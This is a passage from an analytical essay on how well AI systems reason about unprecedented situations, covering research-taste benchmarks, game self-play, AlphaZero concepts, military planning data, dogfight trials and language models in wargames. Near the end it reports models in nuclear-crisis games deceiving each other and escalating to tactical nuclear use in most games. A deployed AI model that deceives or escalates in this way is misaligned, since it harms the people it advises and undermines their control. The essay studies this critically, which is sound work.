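Part of the Epoch test is deciding what to try next, and the best models are already strong at this. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) has a model design experiments for a fixed research problem and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent does all the programming. At least two experts attempted each of the eight problems, 24 experts in all, and the best attempt on each problem is the human standard. The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

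This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Progress measured by the final score has not accelerated in the same way, and its doubling time is 14.6 months. The models seem to be getting much quicker at reaching expert-quality results, but improving more slowly at surpassing them. This difference helps reconcile TasteVal with the Epoch test, which required a result good enough to count as a discovery.

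Models do worse when ideas can't be scored quickly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals based on the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. Models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

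Agreement with people is an imperfect measure of originality, since the first two tests would count a brilliant idea that nobody else had as a miss. But all three results are consistent with the same explanation, which is that training and search both need a score to improve against, and nobody has a quick way to score whether a question is worth asking.

### Does reasoning learned in one game carry over to others?

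A game supplies a score too, and researchers have tried to use it to train reasoning that works elsewhere. In ordinary self-play, a model gets credit for winning whether it used a general method or a trick that works only in that game. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, change the credit A for each game to

A_new = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

GPT-4 sets both extra terms based on the model's reasoning. The first, φ, ranges from 0 to 1. It is high for general methods, such as listing the cases and computing an expected value, and low for game-specific knowledge, such as "King beats Queen". The second, ψ, ranges from −1 to 1 and rewards reasoning that develops from turn to turn.

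A model with 4 billion weights was trained on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a negotiation game. It was then tested against Gemini 2.0 Flash on three games it hadn't practised, as was a model trained with SPIRAL, an earlier method that rewards only the outcome.

| Unfamiliar game | Win rate, SPIRAL | Win rate, Stratagem |
|---|---|---|
| Snake | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Pig Dice | 0.76 | 0.96 |
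| Truth and Deception | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The gains are small. Feng and colleagues report ten matches per game, so a difference of 0.20 is two matches. A win rate of 0.76 isn't possible over ten matches, though, so the scoring must have been more complicated than that. The paper gives no figures for the untrained model on these games, so it is unclear how much either kind of training helped.

Scores also rose on mathematics and programming. On one set of 30 competition problems, the share solved rose from 10% to 20%, a gain of three problems. On HumanEval, a larger set of programming exercises, it rose by about ten points to 78%. But a stronger model marked the reasoning throughout, so some of the improvement may have come from the marking rather than the games. I count this as weak evidence for transfer between games, and as no evidence yet about how a model would handle a skilled opponent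 with a new idea.

### Concepts from AlphaZero

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned from the rules and from playing against itself, without any human games, so it could have found ideas that people had missed. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas inside its network and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for a list of weights v such that

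v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

The researchers looked for a vector v with as few non-zero entries as possible, so that it would pick out something specific. They kept a candidate only if a weaker network could learn it from example positions and apply it to other positions, and if AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did.

Four grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and were tested again on new ones. All four improved. With only four players, practice or general exposure to AlphaZero's style may explain part of the improvement. But the result suggests that self-play can produce ideas that are absent from the record of human play and general enough for a person to use in a new position.

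AlphaZero learned through self-play, with exact rules, a definite result for each game, and as many games as it could run. KataGo had the same advantages and still misjudged rings of stones. A program can discover a concept through self-play only if its practice games reach positions where the concept matters.

### What a contest takes away

These successes relied on conditions that an opponent can remove.

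| Task | What checks an idea | Are the rules fixed? | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | A program, at every step | Yes | Computing time |
| Grid puzzle | Examples that some wrong rules also fit | Yes | Computing time |
| New training method | A noisy experiment | Yes | Many hours of computing |
| Attack on a frozen Go program | The result of each game | Yes | Computing time |
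| Contest with a live opponent | The opponent's reply | Not always | A loss, and a warning to the opponent |

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. Scores from March 2026 were below 1%. The result is impressive evidence that the model can learn unfamiliar rules by acting. But no opponent in these games studies the player and changes tactics in response.

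A way to check whether an idea works is probably the hardest of the missing conditions to replace. A proof is correct regardless of who reads it, but a feint's success depends on what the opponent believes, which the opponent has good reason to hide. A player can rely on its own judgement instead, but then nothing catches its blind spots, as happened with KataGo.

A simulation of the opponent is a better substitute, and it lets the planner retry without consequences again. But the simulation's mistakes matter more the harder the planner searches. When workable plans are rare, the bad plans it wrongly approves will outnumber them, even if it approves only a small share of the bad ones. The planner may also find plans that work only because of an error in the simulation, much as Fable 5 found scores that were only noise.

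The attackers who beat KataGo could rehearse against the program itself and keep a strategy once it won, however absurd it looked. They found a new tactic the same way AI systems find new theorems, by proposing candidates and checking them. KataGo wasn't learning during those games, so it couldn't search for a reply in the same way. In a contest, propose-and-check reasoning favours whichever side can rehearse against an accurate copy of the other.

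## Planning for tactics that no military record contains

Military planners can seldom rehearse against an accurate copy of the enemy, and records of past wars are a poor substitute. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) discusses forecasts based on a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, whereas the chess network of Mészáros and colleagues learned from about half a billion positions. The battles also differ widely, since the period runs from the Russo-Japanese War to the Gulf War. A planner might want precedents that match the current case on five features, such as terrain and main weapons. If each feature rules out two-thirds of the remaining battles, only about three of the 752 are left.

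Record keepers may also have reasons to distort the records. In Vietnam, American headquarters measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units inflated the counts to please their superiors. Gallitelli cites a study in which only 2% of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. A model trained on those figures would partly learn what officers wanted to report. Chadwick and colleagues write that military data is often too scarce or unreliable for accurate models, so developers have to generate data with simulators.

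War also changes faster than most subjects of machine learning. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on the conditions that military AI needs, lists eight features of tasks that suit machine learning, including plentiful examples, clear feedback and a stable relation between inputs and right answers. Only one, tolerance for error, seems to fit war easily, and it doesn't apply to nuclear operations. If AI speeds up war, as many expect, its training data will go out of date sooner.

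The same article discusses an argument by the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in 1985 from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. Parnas pointed out that programmers can't write fire-control software without assuming something about the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy can change some of those weapons on the day of battle. Militaries usually fix such errors in the field. For example, programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and crews in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of their computer trucks. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

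Game-playing systems have needed similar repairs. When human players found situations that the poker program Libratus handled badly, its developers computed better play overnight. OpenAI's researchers had to modify OpenAI Five each time Dota 2's developers changed the game, as Scharre (2023) recounts in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*.

### The spy plane and the ironclad

On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane flying at about 70,000 feet. The plane relied on height for protection, because Soviet fighters couldn't climb that far. The CIA had already flown 23 missions deep into Soviet airspace without losing an aircraft. A forecaster who knew only that record might apply the rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet:

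(losses so far + 1) / (flights so far + 2) = 1/25 = 4%

A more cautious forecaster could say with 95% confidence that the risk was below about 12%. Both figures are valid only if the next flight faces the same dangers as the earlier ones, but the Soviet Union had been installing new S-75 missiles throughout the period.

A forecaster who reasoned from the S-75 missile's performance would have been much more worried. According to the CIA's own history of the programme, Air Force analysts warned in March 1960 that the missile would probably hit a target at 70,000 feet if its crew had enough notice. An S-75 had already destroyed a Taiwanese reconnaissance plane at about 65,000 feet in October 1959. China credited its fighter pilots to keep the missile secret, so anyone who relied on the public record would have wrongly concluded that a fighter had shot the plane down.

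Planning software can build in the same kind of assumption. The slides *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain* (Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues, 2022) show a planner's risk map with the believed range of an enemy missile already drawn in. A program that receives only the finished map can't account for the possibility that the range is wrong. According to Dietterich (2024), designers of safety-critical systems usually list the known hazards and leave a margin of safety around each. The U-2's altitude was such a margin, and it protected the plane only until missiles could reach that height.

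The first battles with armoured ships disproved a different assumption. On 8 March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* attacked a Union fleet of wooden ships at Hampton Roads. It rammed and sank the *Cumberland* and set the *Congress* on fire. Those two ships together had about 70 guns to the *Virginia*'s ten, but most of their shot bounced off its iron plates.

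A later theory of combat, Lanchester's square law, helps explain what a forecast from earlier battles would have missed. If side A has A guns that each do damage at rate a, and side B has B guns that each do damage at rate b, then A wins when

aA² > bB²

When wooden ships with similar guns fight, a and b are about equal, so a system trained on their battles could ignore both and just count guns. It would compare 70² = 4,900 with 10² = 100 and predict an easy Union victory. But a falls almost to zero against iron, so extra guns hardly help. Someone who knew the law and knew that iron stops shot could have predicted the result without having seen an ironclad fight. The law is only a rough guide, though. It leaves out ramming, and Gallitelli cites mathematicians who seriously doubt that it applies to real battles.

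Some people were already familiar with armoured ships. French armoured batteries had withstood fire from Russian forts in 1855. The Union also knew that the Confederates were building the *Virginia*. The Union's own ironclad, the *Monitor*, arrived that night and fought the *Virginia* to a draw the next day.

In *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, Alspector (2021) proposes that the difficulty of adapting to such surprises is roughly the amount of editing an agent's model needs, divided by the length of the edited model. The U-2's planners needed to change one number, the height a missile could reach. A model of wooden ships would need a new property, armour, and a new rule for damage, so the ironclad should be harder to adapt to. Alspector presents the measure as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It also covers only adaptation. The U-2's planners needed to make only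 a very small edit, but they still didn't make it in time.

### Dogfights in simulators and in the air

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials tested whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, according to the organisers' account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s at close range. The programs first fought five opponents written by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, then fought each other (Host, 2020, *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*). The winner, from the company Heron Systems, faced an experienced F-16 pilot on 20 August 2020.

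Heron's program won 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the event. Scharre gives the score as 15–0, but the host is the better source. Five wins against one pilot are consistent with a true win rate as low as 55%. The simulator also gave the program the other aircraft's exact position, which a real jet's sensors would not provide.

The program often fired head-on as the two aircraft raced towards each other. Scharre reports that it learned this shot without being told to. The tactic was effective but not new to pilots, whose training rules forbid it because of the risk of collision. The program's opponent had therefore never been allowed to practise it. The shot may be less attractive in a real aircraft, where a collision could kill someone, than in a simulator.

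Later tests used real jets. In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against an F-16 with a human pilot over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* says the team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Officials didn't disclose who won. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout. DARPA reported that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so moving the agents from the simulator to a real jet required further work.

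In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter in long-range practice engagements under the control of an AI agent from Helsing. The flights are strong evidence that a learned system can control a fighter safely in a planned exercise, but they offer hardly any evidence of how it would handle surprises, because the test teams built up each engagement in careful stages.

### Marines in a cardboard box

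A much less formal test did involve a surprise. DARPA engineers spent six days training a detection system on a group of US Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, they challenged eight of the Marines to touch the system without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. Another stripped the branches from a fir tree and disguised himself as a tree. The system detected none of the eight.

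The story comes from Phil Root, a DARPA official who knew the project, quoted in Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). He is a reasonable source for the fact that it happened. But there is no published test report, so nobody outside the project can check how well the system worked on ordinary walkers or how many false alarms it raised. The anecdote also can't support an estimate of how often such systems fail.

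The Marines had watched the system learn for six days, so they had a good idea of what it looked for. A human guard who saw a box cross a field would infer that someone was inside, even if the trick was new to them. Engineers could have programmed the system to report anything that moved towards it. That rule would have caught the box and the tree, but it would also have reported every animal that approached.

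### Can a simulator surprise its builders?

If records don't contain the next tactic, a military can try to discover it in simulation, much as self-play finds strategies that no human game contains. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe two such projects in *Stop Saying "AI"*. DARPA's Gamebreaker, launched in 2020, had AI systems look for imbalances and exploitable rules in commercial wargames, in the hope of finding strategies that commanders overlook. The German project GhostPlay simulates air defence, with one AI controlling a swarm of attacking drones and another controlling the defence.

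The idea predates modern machine learning. In 1981, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called EURISKO to design a fleet for a tournament of the science-fiction wargame *Traveller*. Human players favoured balanced fleets of mobile ships. EURISKO's fleet consisted mostly of heavily armed ships that hardly moved, and it won. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, and Lenat won again with a new design. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, because he had spent many evenings weeding out its bad ideas.

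The usual objection is that a simulator contains only what its builders thought possible. Alspector argues similarly that a program that generates novelties for testing already contains every novelty it can test, so a developer should be able to write an agent that copes with all of them. The project report *Using an Evolutionary Algorithm to Anticipate Military Technological Surprises*, for example, describes a search for unexpected military vehicles that varies a list of properties, such as size, material, propulsion and speed range. The search can produce vehicles that nobody has built, but it can't add a property to the list.

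A search can combine the ingredients that a simulation's builders chose into tactics they never considered, so the objection is only partly right. If a plan has ten steps and each step can be any of 20 actions, there are about ten trillion possible plans, and no builder has thought about more than a tiny fraction of them. Heron's head-on shots and EURISKO's immobile fleet were both new combinations of permitted moves. In a simulator of wooden ships, a search might discover a better formation, but it could discover the ironclad only if the builders had let the hull's material vary.

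Running each plan in several simulators with different assumptions would eliminate some plans that exploit a simulator's mistakes, but not those that exploit mistakes all the simulators share. Checking simulators against reality is difficult because few models of combat have been adequately validated apart from those based on physics, as *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reports. The Pentagon's Ender's Foundry project is meant to speed up the exchange between simulation developers and troops in the field, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a secondary source. Faster updates would help only after an enemy has first used a new weapon.

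Organisers can also reject a surprise when they get one. In the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping, and sank 16 American warships in a sudden attack with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. They had other things to test and a schedule to keep, but the later part of the exercise provided little evidence of how the fleet would cope with an enemy like him.

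### Advice for commanders, and who supplies the judgement

Most military AI advises people instead of fighting. *Decision-support systems* combine reports from satellites, drones and other sources, map the forces on each side, and may suggest what to do. In August 2026, NATO announced that its version, the Maven Smart System, was fully operational, according to M.L.R. Smith's essay *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026).

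Some of this planning does not require past examples of the enemy's tactics. Soldier Systems Daily quotes a US Air Force colonel, John Ohlund, on planning a bomber attack that could come from several directions. Each direction has its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling aircraft or cyberattacks. A program can compare the combinations of direction and support quickly because planners already know the options.

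Probasco and colleagues consider predicting an enemy's actions harder than predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which depends on well-understood physics. They also point out that more data can't remove all uncertainty. Many flips of a coin can establish that it lands heads half the time, but not how it will land next. If an enemy picks among three plans at random, even a perfect forecaster has only a one-in-three chance of naming the right one. Partly to guard against distribution shift, their paper recommends that militaries use each system only for tasks on which they have tested it, which by definition excludes responding to an unprecedented tactic.

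Several writers identify judgement as the scarce human contribution. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* defines judgement, as economists do, as deciding how much each outcome is worth. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. As predictions become easier to produce, judgement becomes more valuable. Smith also expects judgement to matter more as machine intelligence becomes abundant, but leaves open whether AI might eventually exercise it. Gallitelli wants commanders to keep the final decision because systems that forecast from past behaviour can't predict when an enemy will do something unconventional. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) focuses less on the model's reliability than on how well people and machines work together under uncertainty.

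Others expect AI to take over much more. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement that AI could end uncertainty in assessing a situation and remove "the influence of the human factor" from political and military decisions. The coin example is a good answer to the claim about uncertainty. Scharre, who is more moderate, thinks that AI's unfamiliar way of fighting could be a major advantage for militaries that understand AI's weaknesses, and that leaders may have to decide whether to trust advice they can't fully follow.

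Part of this disagreement comes from using "judgement" for two different abilities. One is deciding which outcomes are worth fighting a war for, which requires values that better forecasts can't replace. The other is the skill of working out what an enemy is doing when nothing similar has happened before, and AI may be better at this than people. AI systems have proved new theorems and learned unfamiliar games, so it is hard to argue that machines can't reason without precedent. But those systems had quick and reliable feedback, which a commander usually lacks. Gallitelli's argument also applies to people, whose expectations of an enemy come from past experience too.

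### Language models in wargames

Language models might supply some of this skill, since they have read about far more wars than any database of battles contains. Recent tests have mostly measured how aggressive the models are. In the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, published by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues in 2025, seven models answered questions about 400 scenarios written by experts. The researchers varied the countries involved. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The models chose from listed responses and faced no opponent, so the test couldn't measure how they would react to an unexpected move.

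In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Payne varied the kind of crisis and whether the game had a deadline. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about what the other side believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when a deadline approached.

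That last result shows the risk of relying on a model's past behaviour, since something as ordinary as a deadline changed it sharply. But the models picked their actions from a fixed ladder of escalation, and Payne did not introduce a weapon or tactic that the rules left out. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, but strategists have written about such crises since the 1950s, and the models' training data contains plenty of that writing. We therefore can't tell from the games whether the models reasoned originally about a crisis or used that literature skilfully. Newer models have also replaced all three.

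An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but differed on many individual actions. Agreement with experts is a doubtful measure here, because the experts may be wrong about a truly new problem.

### How well do human commanders cope?

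Experienced people also rely heavily on recognition. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at fires. In about 80% of cases, the commanders had recognised a familiar type of situation and thought of an action that usually worked, without comparing options. They then used their understanding of how fires behave to imagine how the action would play out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the action or considered another. Klein calls this *recognition-primed decision making*.

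In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than the lieutenant expected. Those surprises were enough for the lieutenant to order everyone out without knowing what was wrong. The floor soon collapsed, and the main fire turned out to have been in the basement. Cases like this come from people who survived to describe them, so they don't show how often such warnings fail.

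Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long been sceptical of expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on when to trust it. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have had a chance to learn from feedback. Firefighters attend many fires and soon see the results of their decisions. A general may fight one or two wars in a career, and the second may be quite unlike the first.

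Training can partly make up for this, but it can also teach the wrong lesson. Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* that scripted exercises reward officers for recognising how the exercise works, much as a language model does better on a test once it has learned the test's pattern. They propose AI-controlled opponents, which could vary their behaviour more cheaply than human instructors can. These would expose officers to more kinds of enemy, but only those the AI can produce.

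Conceptual reasoning has also misled commanders. Before October 1973, Israeli military intelligence held that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. The theory was reasonable, since Israel's air force had destroyed Egypt's on the ground in 1967. But it no longer applied once Egypt's leaders changed their goal to a limited advance across the Suez Canal, which needed little air support because it stayed close to their own anti-aircraft missiles. Israeli analysts saw the troops gather but took this for an exercise, partly because an attack made no sense under the theory.

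Historians study such failures because they were disasters, while a surprise that a commander saw through in time may leave little trace. The record therefore doesn't provide a human success rate to compare with a machine's. A fair comparison would give officers and AI systems the same campaign, the same information and the same unannounced change. Chao and colleagues came close with HYDRA's simulated missions, but they compared HYDRA only with another program.
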